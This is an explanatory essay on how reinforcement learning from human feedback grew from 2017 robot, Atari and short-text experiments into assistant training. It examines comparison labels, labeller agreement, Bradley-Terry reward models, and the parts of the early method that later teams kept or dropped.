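# How the Simple Tasks of Early Human-Preference Experiments Shaped AI Alignment Methods

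## The early experiments and the method they shared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method between 2017 and 2020 on simulated robots, Atari games and language models that wrote a sentence or two at a time. In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic used it to build general-purpose assistants, and it became the standard way to train them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still organises its RLHF chapter around the same parts.

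Some of those parts may suit any model that serves people. Others may remain because they suited early experiments, such as training a one-legged robot or a model that added one cheerful sentence to a novel, and nobody has had a strong reason to remove them. The difference matters more now that the same models also work as agents, which take many steps with tools to finish a task.

### Policies, rewards and reward models

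In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error. In each situation it takes an action and receives a *reward*, a number that is higher the better things went. The model chooses its actions by following a *policy*, which *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) defines as a probability for each available action in each situation. Training changes those probabilities so that the total reward over an *episode*, one complete attempt at the task, tends to go up.

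In Pong, the actions are paddle movements and the reward is the points scored. A language model roughly fits the same scheme. Its actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), the situation is the text so far, and the policy is the model itself, since it already gives every possible next token a probability. In the early language experiments, an episode was one continuation of a story or one summary.

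The simplest form of the training step is close to ordinary training on text. Suppose the policy $\pi$ has just produced a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the response earns a reward $r(x,y)$. The update then follows the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\right].$$

Without the factor $r$, this rule would be plain imitation, making the given text more probable. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the factor gives responses with higher rewards a stronger push. The language experiments of 2019 and 2020 used a related rule, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update moves the policy.

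Unlike games, most tasks that people want done don't come with a score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Someone would have to write the reward as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a formula that captures the goal only roughly will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Having a person watch and give the rewards instead would be far too expensive, because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

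The solution was a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from a modest number of human judgments how to score any output. The policy then trains against this network, which can score as many outputs as training requires.

One more quantity came in with the language models. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write $\rho$ for the *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model from which training started. Then

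$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The distance between the trained policy and the reference model is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable a text is under the policy than under the reference model, averaged over texts the policy writes. The unit is the *nat*. Two identical models are 0 nats apart. At 10 nats, a typical output is about 22,000 times as probable as it was before training. The language experiments subtracted a *KL penalty* from the reward, which grew with this distance and kept the policy near its starting point. The 2017 policies began from random behaviour, so they had no starting model worth staying near.

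### The loop

The three central studies, from 2017, 2019 and 2020, all ran the same loop:

1. The current policy produces outputs, such as clips of a robot moving or several continuations of one text.
2. *Labellers*, people paid to judge a model's outputs, look at two or more of them and pick the best. Each choice is a *comparison label*.
3. The researchers fit the reward model to the labels, so that outputs people chose score higher than outputs they passed over.
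4. The policy trains to raise its score from the reward model, less the KL penalty in the language experiments.

Outputs from the improved policy can then go back to the labellers. The 2017 team ran all of these processes at the same time, while the 2020 team sent its labellers large batches. Step 3 also needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The studies used the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores.

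The loop gets a lot of training from each human judgment. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used at most 60,000 labels to train a reward model, then trained the policy on 2 million episodes. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did.

### Robots, stories and Reddit posts

Christiano and colleagues began with tasks whose true reward they knew but hid from the policy. Eight were simulated robotics tasks. Contractors got a short description of each task, watched pairs of clips, each about a second and a half long, and chose the clip in which better things happened. Each choice typically took three to five seconds. With 700 labels per task, the policies nearly matched ones trained on the true reward, though training was less steady.

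Seven Atari games were harder and took 5,500 labels each. In Enduro, a driving game, the policy beat a standard algorithm that had access to the real score, because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which gave the policy something to learn from early on. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level. The authors suspected that short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

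Then they tried behaviours that had no reward function. After 900 comparisons, which the authors made themselves in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could repeatedly do a backflip and land upright. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. Because there was no score to check against, the evidence for these behaviours is video and the authors' own judgment, though a backflip is fairly easy to recognise.

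Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the loop to a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Their stylistic continuation task gave the model 32 to 64 tokens from a book and had it write 24 more. Labellers saw four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one or, in a second version, the most vividly descriptive. They preferred the model trained with 5,000 labels to the untuned one for 88% of excerpts in the happy version and 86% in the descriptive version. Training with 20,000 labels did no better.

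The same team also used as many as 60,000 labels to train models to summarize news articles and Reddit posts in up to 75 tokens. Labellers preferred these summaries to the untuned model's more than nine times in ten, although the models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their models only on Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. In their TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") task, the model had to summarize a post in fewer than 48 tokens. They collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summary to the one by the post's own author 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate such human-written summaries, 43% of the time. Some of the advantage came from the longer summaries that the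 models trained on feedback wrote, but length was not the main reason for it. Correcting for length lowered the preference rate by about five percentage points, and labellers still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

| Year | Task | Length of each output judged | Labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Eight simulated robot tasks | Clips of about 1.5 seconds | 700 per task | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
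| 2017 | Seven Atari games | Clips of about 1.7 seconds | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games; ahead of true-reward training on Enduro, stuck on the first level of Qbert |
| 2017 | Backflip | Clips of 1 to 2 seconds | 900 | Robot flips, lands upright and repeats |
| 2019 | Stylistic continuation | 24 tokens | 5,000 per style | Preferred to the untuned model for 88% (happy) and 86% (descriptive) of excerpts |
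| 2019 | Summaries of news and Reddit posts | Up to 75 tokens | Up to 60,000 per model | Preferred to the untuned model for 91% (news) and 96% (Reddit) of texts, mostly by copying |
| 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | Under 48 tokens | 64,832 | 1.3B model preferred to human summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times larger |

### Why the researchers chose these tasks

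In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for teaching goals that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate. For example, nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a one-legged machine's body, but anyone can see whether the machine has done one. The team also wanted ordinary people to be able to teach the system affordably. They estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labelling at the US minimum wage.

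Those two numbers mattered because many machine learning researchers at the time thought that training on human judgments was too expensive to be practical. Christiano wanted a working basic version before anyone tried more ambitious schemes, in which AI systems would help people judge work they could not judge alone. Robots and Atari games were the field's standard test beds, so other researchers would recognise a success there.

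The move to language had a similar motive. People mostly express what they value in words, and Ziegler and colleagues considered communication between people and models necessary for those later schemes, such as debate, in which models argue in front of a human judge. A more ordinary reason was that researchers had been training text models on automatic scores such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. A high ROUGE score is a poor guide to whether a summary is good.

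Stiennon and colleagues chose summarization because it had a long research history and because its quality is hard to measure without asking someone. They used Reddit posts rather than news articles because news left little room to show an improvement. Their labellers preferred a copy of a news article's first three sentences to the human-written reference summary. They also kept only posts whose human-written summary was between 24 and 48 tokens long, to limit the effect of length on the judgments, so the outputs in this experiment were short partly by design.

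The researchers also chose tasks where mistakes would do little harm. A reader can catch an inaccurate summary by checking the original. Stiennon and colleagues expected later systems to make mistakes that are harder to spot and do more harm, and they proposed working next on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate. They and the other researchers knew that people could judge the early tasks cheaply and fairly reliably.

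### The assistants of 2022

Two systems extended the method to general use. One was OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built from the language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They write that their method follows the 2019 and 2020 papers, and the steps are the same after a first stage in which the model imitates answers written by labellers. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and about 40 contractors supplied the labels. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

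The tasks had changed far more than the method. Open-ended writing made up 45.6% of the customer prompts used to collect the comparisons, question answering 15%, brainstorming 11.2% and chat 8.4%. Summarization, the only task in the 2020 experiment, made up 4.2%.

Unlike the people who labelled backflips, labellers now had to guess what an absent customer had meant by a prompt. OpenAI wanted the answers to be helpful, honest and harmless, but those aims can conflict when a customer asks for something dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers prioritise helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Early in the project they also had labellers mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but they stopped because this required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text.

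Anthropic's assistant went further from the early set-up. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters on any text-based task. At each turn, the worker chose between two replies, and the conversation then continued. A typical conversation included about four choices. The team picked dialogue because people have strong intuitions about it that are hard to turn into rules, and because almost any text task can be done in conversation.

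Labellers for the 2017 robot tasks had a written guide to each task ("the robot should move to the right as fast as possible"), but Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It collected the two kinds of judgment separately, with roughly 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm. In the harm conversations, workers tried to provoke the model, for instance by asking for help robbing a bank, and marked the more harmful reply.

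A reward model trained mainly on one kind of judgment then did much worse than chance on the other. A model that has learned to favour the most useful answer will also favour the more useful answer to a harmful request, such as one for help planning a robbery. Training on a mixture of both sets fixed much of this problem, and larger models handled it better. Still, Bai and colleagues were using one score to represent two aims that sometimes conflict, a difficulty that the stylistic continuation task could hardly have produced.

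### Why a part might survive

The 2022 teams changed some details of the method but kept its main parts. Whether a part still belongs depends partly on why they kept it.

The early stylistic continuation task may have needed the KL penalty. Labellers judged only the mood or vividness of a text, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the writing coherent and on topic. One can ask whether training an assistant still requires the penalty for that purpose.

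Part of this may also come from older theory. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the optimization methods of RLHF to control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems, where success is clearly defined. They argue that assumptions from that setting persist when RLHF is applied to language, where success is often not clearly defined. The 2017 authors acknowledged that their basic approach followed work that Riad Akrour and others had published in 2012 and 2014 on much smaller problems.

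Researchers also chose parts of the method for convenience. Ouyang and colleagues write that they had InstructGPT's labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time to speed up the collection of comparisons.

These causes overlap, and the evidence for them varies in quality. Researchers' own explanations of their choices are the easiest evidence to find but probably the weakest, since they may give a principled reason in the paper for a choice they made mostly for convenience. Ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one part and run the training again to see what changes, provide better evidence. But the result can depend on the task. In 2019, collecting fresh labels during training helped with summaries but made no difference to style.

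The most direct evidence of whether a part of the method is needed comes from later attempts to do without it, because they use the tasks that matter now. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a family of methods, descended from direct preference optimization (DPO), that adjust the policy directly on the preference data and skip the separate reward model. If such a method trains an equally good assistant, then assistants did not need a separate reward model, regardless of how much it helped the robots in the early experiments. DPO still learns from people's choices between outputs, so its success would not show whether comparisons are the right data to collect.

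## Asking people which output is better

The comparison label has changed less since 2017 than most of the method. Labellers still pick the best of two or more outputs, although the outputs are now full answers on any subject instead of clips of a moving robot. Early researchers asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten partly for reasons that had more to do with simulated robots, or with supervising contractors, than with how people judge writing.

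### Comparisons and scores in the robot experiments

A labeller in the 2017 experiments could choose one of the two clips, call them equally good, or say they could not be compared. Christiano and colleagues counted "equal" as half a vote for each clip and discarded the "cannot compare" answers.

They also chose the length of the clips to save labellers' time. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Past a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length, so the team used the shortest clips in that range. In Akrour's earlier experiments, people had compared whole attempts at a task. By using clips instead, the 2017 team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human effort.

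The researchers preferred comparisons to scores mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. To see how the choice affected training, the researchers ran an ablation that replaced people with a program that knew the true reward. The program either picked the better of two clips or gave the exact total reward for each clip, and the researchers trained reward models on both kinds of answer.

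The comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. The team thought this was because reward totals on these tasks vary greatly in size, which makes them hard for a network to predict. On Atari, the researchers had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign, so scale was not a problem. The two kinds of label gave quite different results from game to game on Atari, but neither was consistently better.

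This is weaker evidence for comparisons than it looks. The program's scores were perfect, so the ablation could not show whether people's scores are worse than people's comparisons. It showed that the true rewards of simulated robots are hard to predict. Scoring a chatbot's answer from 1 to 10 avoids that problem because the range is fixed.

### Why the 2019 team gave up ratings

Ziegler and colleagues tried having real labellers give marks from 1 to 10. A mark can give more information than a choice, but the team had trouble telling which labellers were doing the job well. Two good labellers would often put texts in much the same order but use different numbers, so the researchers had to rescale everyone's marks. If most marks fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The marks also drifted during training, because labellers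 adjusted their standards as the policy's output changed.

The team switched to asking people for the best of four texts. This yielded more information each time someone read a prompt, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Scores have a real drawback whenever people label the outputs of a policy that is still training, because the labelers' standards can drift. The other complaints about scores were mostly about checking the work of freelancers, whom the researchers could reach only through a contractor, Scale AI.

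People still found the choice hard. When two of the authors judged the same happy continuations or Reddit summaries, they picked the same one of four texts about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Labellers agreed with each other and with the authors only 38% to 46% of the time. The choice was hard partly because all four texts often came from the same policy and were much alike. Summaries can also be bad in different ways. If one is inaccurate, another leaves out the main point and a third repeats itself, the labeller has to decide which fault is worst, and honest people will disagree.

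"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggests that labellers could describe what is wrong with a summary, or correct it, instead of choosing the best one. Two people who disagree about the worst fault may still accept that the other has found a real one, which would also make careless work easier to spot. The paper left this idea for future work.

### Training labellers to agree

Stiennon and colleagues kept comparisons but went back to pairs, and they focused on selecting, training and supporting the labellers. New recruits worked through a paid training set, and for some pairs they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept recruits who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It answered questions in a shared chat room and held video calls about disagreements. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what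 each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a test set of pairs, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error. Random answers to a two-way question match half the time, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019. The last column of the table rescales them so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

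| Experiment | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Chance | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, best of four | Authors with each other | 61–62% | 25% | 0.48–0.49 |
| 2019, best of four | Labellers with each other | 38–46% | 25% | 0.17–0.28 |
| 2020, pairs | Labellers with researchers | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| 2020, pairs | Researchers with each other | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| 2022, InstructGPT | Labellers who made the training data | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
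| 2022, InstructGPT | A separate group of labellers | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |

The rescaling is rough, since people who disagree about the best of four texts may still agree on most of the pairs among them. Even so, the researchers' agreement with each other hardly changed between 2019 and 2020, while the labellers' agreement with the researchers rose to about the same level. This suggests that the rise came mostly from better training and selection of labellers, rather than from the change from four texts to two.

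When the 2020 researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. They could settle most disputes because they had defined the task as writing summaries they judged to be good. By that standard, a labeller who disagreed with them was mistaken, whereas nobody has the authority to decide what a stranger wants from a chatbot.

The team also found that taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% on the pairs where they could check. They still usually paid for one label per pair, because they wanted as many comparisons as possible.

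### Rankings turned into pairs

Ouyang and colleagues broke each of the InstructGPT labellers' rankings of four to nine answers down into pairs. A ranking of $K$ answers contains

$$\binom{K}{2}=\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The labeller reads the prompt once for all of them.

The 36 pairs carry less information than 36 separate judgments, because many of them follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking must put A above C. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 orders, and recording one takes about 18.5 bits, roughly half the 36 bits that 36 independent either-or judgments would hold.

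Because of this overlap, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data when the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model was trained on it repeatedly. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step and averaging over them. The network then had to process only nine answers instead of 36 pairs, and a long ranking counted for no more than a short one.

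InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about as often as those who had judged summaries, although they were judging everything from stories to factual questions. The screening test that the main group had passed probably doesn't explain this, since a separate group that hadn't taken it agreed slightly more often. Labellers were told to skip prompts whose meaning was very unclear, which probably helped. The models' mistakes may have helped too, because the choice is easy when one answer follows the instruction and the other ignores it. Better models make fewer such mistakes, so the remaining choices depend more on taste.

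### How far people agree about an assistant's answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the individual judgments behind two public collections of assistant data. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from those ratings. Leaving out pairs on which nobody felt strongly, they found that people disagreed about which answer was better for 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one person who found it significantly better than the other.

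They then read samples of the disagreements to find the causes, allowing more than one for each. Length was the most common, playing a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words on the factors to consider and another wrote 53 words. Unclear prompts played a part in about a fifth of the disagreements. When told to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt. Mistakes in the answers, which labellers can miss or weigh differently, played a part in only 14% and 24%, respectively.

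Training like that used in 2020 could make labellers agree about the necklace, but only by giving them a rule about length, and users would still want different things. Such a rule did little harm for summaries of Reddit posts because the team had already limited their length. For an assistant, the rule would tell labellers which length to prefer, when the purpose of collecting their labels was to learn what people prefer.

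Other measurements of agreement are higher. In *TaP* (2025), people judging 300 pairs of answers from two models agreed nearly 80% of the time, even though they could declare a tie. The rate depends on which pairs people see and on what counts as a disagreement, so no single rate describes assistant data.

A person can also disagree with their own earlier answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few cases, that gap could be chance, but the researchers dropped the slight preferences from their tests of models. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues had instead found it better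 to keep their less confident labels, which were less useful but still improved the reward model.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels don't reflect any preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and will often answer differently when asked again. Labellers also interpret words such as "helpful" differently, taking it to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable, and a person who always reads the word the same way will still look consistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent people from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts and the average rating moved by 13 points out of 100. Removing purely random answers would have had less effect, because they would have mostly cancelled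 out.

Those ratings were of value-laden material, where one would expect the most trouble, and the paper acknowledges that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Choices between happy sentences were often close, but labellers at least knew which quality to look for. Many comparisons of an assistant's answers are clear-cut, but the disputed ones include much of what companies most want feedback on, such as when to refuse.

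### Asking for more than a choice

A comparison label records which of an assistant's two answers a labeller preferred, but not why, or whether either answer was good. The winner may have been more accurate, kinder, safer or just shorter. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a fundamental flaw in today's preference data, which include both answers but ignore the difference that decided between them. Several groups have therefore asked labellers for more information.

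*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a fair comparison of formats, since it collected three kinds of label on the same answers. Labellers rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other, or that neither was valid, and explained why. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, which has nearly 3,000 prompts, each with two answers from which the model has to pick the intended one.

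The model trained on helpfulness marks scored 93.0, and the one trained on plain comparisons scored 91.5. Training on marks for all five attributes instead of helpfulness alone gave 92.4. The score for comparisons rose to 92.7 when the researchers gave a "much better" three times the weight of a "slightly better". Taking the model trained on marks and training it further on weighted comparisons gave 93.7. The two formats seem to hold somewhat different information, since labellers consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness marks.

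These differences are small, and a test made of pairs should, if anything, favour comparisons. The result at least shows that ratings from people don't always fail as they did in 2019. Wang and colleagues used several labellers for each answer and a fixed set of answers, so labellers didn't have to adjust their standards as a policy changed.

They also raised agreement by removing disputed cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on the raw comparisons was 0.489. The researchers kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart and the 22% on which their average was near zero. Agreement rose to 0.878. This filtering makes sense if disagreement is mostly error, but *Diverging Preferences* disputes that.

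Labellers can also give the strength of a preference as a sum of money. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), five labellers stated how much they would pay to get the better answer, on more than 25,000 pairs. They estimated that this took 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing. Training on the amounts gave a mean squared error 56% lower than training on the choices alone, so the amounts contained information about strength that the choices did not. Strength matters when a model has to weigh a slight gain in style for many users against a dangerous mistake for a few. But two people may name different amounts for equally strong preferences, just as they may use a 1-to-10 scale differently, and five labellers are too few to show how serious this problem would be.

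Labelling each answer as good, normal or bad would show whether the preferred answer in a comparison was actually good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) added such labels to comparison data for reward models of four sizes. The average score over four benchmarks fell slightly for the three smaller models and rose by 0.7 points for the largest. Without RewardBench, whose questions may have leaked into training data, all four models improved, by 0.3 to 1.0 points. The labels barely help a reward model choose between two answers, but they may still be useful to someone who needs to know when no answer is acceptable.

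Written feedback comes closest to what Ziegler and colleagues proposed, and the results depend on how researchers use it. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, training a model to write out the labellers' reasons before naming the better answer made it worse at choosing. It scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for the same kind of model trained only to name the better answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, instead used people's criticisms to check judge models, which are language models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. With only two options, a judge can easily choose correctly for bad reasons. In one example, a judge correctly preferred one account of the French Revolution, but it cited better structure and called both accounts accurate. The human critic had rejected the other account for historical errors. Across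 several leading models, 20% to 30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique.

The researchers then rewarded judges for the right choice and added a bonus if their main criticisms matched the human's. These judges chose better than judges rewarded only for the choice. This supports the 2019 idea that models learn more from a description of the faults than from a verdict, though here the description was added to a comparison. Written criticism is expensive to collect, so the researchers also trained a model to predict the bonus from a smaller set of human critiques, which worked about as well as having human critiques for every example.

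At the other extreme, many chatbots let users give a single answer a thumbs up or down. The user does not have to read a second answer, and some training methods, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), can learn from these votes. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, lists them among the alternatives that researchers have explored less than comparisons. In principle they have the same weakness as ratings, since users may differ in how good an answer must be to get a thumbs up.

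Lambert writes that training on comparisons is still the common practice in 2026, with ratings often kept as additional information. Even when labellers grade how strongly they prefer an answer, as Anthropic's did in 2022 on an eight-point scale, developers have often reduced the grade to a winner and a loser before training. The way companies buy labels, as Lambert describes it, may explain why. A small contract costs around $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and data that don't fit the buyer's existing training software often go to waste. Under these conditions, it is hard to justify a new format that improves a benchmark by a point or two, even if the developer would learn much more from it about why people liked an answer.

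## Turning comparisons into a single score

The 2017 team turned comparison labels into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for rating competitors from their match results. The teams that trained language models kept the formula but changed what they scored and dropped several other parts of the 2017 method.

### The formula and its loss

Suppose that every output has a score $r$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

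$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Nobody knows the scores, so researchers adjust the reward model until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible. For a label in which output $w$ beat output $l$, this means making the following loss small:

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(w)-r(l))}}.$$

The loss is close to zero when the reward model scores the winner far above the loser. When the model has the order wrong, the loss grows roughly linearly with the gap between the two scores. Training lowers the average loss over all the labels. For a choice among four texts, Ziegler and colleagues used the same formula with all four scores in the denominator.

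The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. The labels therefore don't determine where zero is, and researchers have to choose it. Christiano and colleagues shifted their scores to an average of zero. They also set the standard deviation to 1 for robots and 0.05 for Atari, because the settings of a reinforcement learning algorithm depend on how large the rewards are. In 2019 the team adjusted the scores so that texts from the reference model had an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

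The missing zero point can matter a great deal for a robot. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to every reward, the robot gains 1 point per step instead, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Both versions fit comparisons between clips of equal length equally well. The 2017 experiments avoided this problem because every episode had the same length. The team had fixed the length for a different reason, to keep the timing of an episode's end from giving away information about the task. A language model that gets one score per text also avoids the problem, since the constant is added only once.

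The formula gives definite predictions. A gap of 1 between two scores means that people should prefer the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and a gap of 5 means 99.3%. Christiano and colleagues thought such confidence was unrealistic, because people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is. They assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction for a gap of 5 to

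$$0.9\times 0.993+0.1\times 0.5=0.944.$$

With this allowance, no prediction can exceed 95%, so a careless click adds less to the loss. If a labeller picks the output that the model scores 5 points lower, the loss is 5.0 without the allowance and 2.9 with it. The loss with the allowance never exceeds 3.0, however wide the gap between the scores.

The logistic curve comes from an assumption about how labellers choose. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that the main RLHF papers never stated this assumption. In their account, each output has a true score, each labeller adds a personal bias to it, and the labeller picks the output with the higher total. This gives the Bradley-Terry model if the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, or a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 if they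 follow a normal distribution. Christiano and colleagues compared their scores to chess ratings, which use the logistic version because it fits game results better and is easier to calculate with.

Unlike a chess player, who plays many games, an answer in a preference dataset is typically compared with only one other. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot league in which 130 models averaged more than 26,000 matches each. One comparison per answer is too little to estimate each answer's score separately. The method works because a neural network scores an answer from features it shares with other answers. Sun and colleagues also prove that, given enough labels and a reasonably smooth true score, the network's scores approach the true ones, apart from the unknown constant.

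### From moments to whole texts

The 2017 reward model scored one moment at a time, based on what the robot or player observed and the action it took. Christiano and colleagues added up the scores over each clip, which had 15 to 60 moments for robots and 25 for Atari, and put the two clips' totals into the formula. A labeller's choice therefore gave the network information about dozens of moments, but not about which of them had led to the choice. The network had to learn this from many clips. The policy then received a reward at every step.

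Ziegler and colleagues gave each whole text a single score, judged together with its prompt, instead of summing scores over a clip. This suits summaries, where one wrong name can spoil thirty good words. But the score no longer shows which words lowered it, which makes training harder when outputs are long.

For the robots, a reward model with two layers of 64 units had been enough. A model that judges writing has to understand language, so the 2019 team started from a copy of the language model. That model turns the text it has read into 1,280 numbers, which it normally uses to predict the next token. The researchers replaced the prediction step with a linear layer, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the score. They set these weights at random and then trained the reward model on the labels.

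The policy and the reward model thus began as copies of one network, and the team tried several times to keep them as one. A shared network would have needed less computing, and the researchers hoped that the reward model would improve along with the policy, making it harder for the policy to exploit. But they had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model, compared with 2 million episodes for the policy. To keep the reward model accurate throughout the policy's training, they had to train the shared network on the same labels many times, and it overfitted. This is a practical reason for using two networks, and it depends on how scarce the labels are.

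### What the language experiments left out

The 2017 method had three further parts that the 2019 method lacked:

- **An ensemble.** The team trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels and averaged their normalized scores.
- **Choice of queries.** The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as people would see, and showed them the pairs on which the three models disagreed most.
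- **The error allowance.** The formula included the 10% chance of a random answer.

The evidence on why they disappeared is thin. The best evidence is about the choice of queries. The 2017 ablations showed that picking pairs by disagreement gave worse results on some tasks than picking them at random. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation to their goal of asking the questions whose answers would teach the model most. Ziegler and colleagues thought such techniques could work with labels collected in batches, but left them for later.

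"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives no reason for dropping the ensemble or the error allowance. Cost probably explains the ensemble, since three small networks for a robot cost almost nothing to run, while using three copies of a language model triples the cost. Keeping the allowance would have added no expense. It may have seemed less necessary because the team trained on the labels only once, which gives a network less opportunity to memorise mistakes, but this is a guess. The labels were certainly no more reliable, since labellers in 2019 often disagreed about the best of four texts. Researchers have since returned to ensembles to protect against overfitted reward models, which suggests that ensembles are still useful for training assistants.

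### Summed reward or regret

The 2017 formula also included the assumption that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues doubted this. They imagined one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

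Their alternative was that people judge by *regret*, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

$$V^*(\text{start})-\Big(\sum r+V^*(\text{end})\Big),$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that a perfect policy would still collect from a given situation. Suppose that a crash costs 100 points and a scrape costs 1. The first car starts out safe, at a value of 0, and ends at a value of −100, so its regret is 100. The second starts at −1, because a scrape is now the best it can hope for. It loses that point and ends safe, so its regret is 0.

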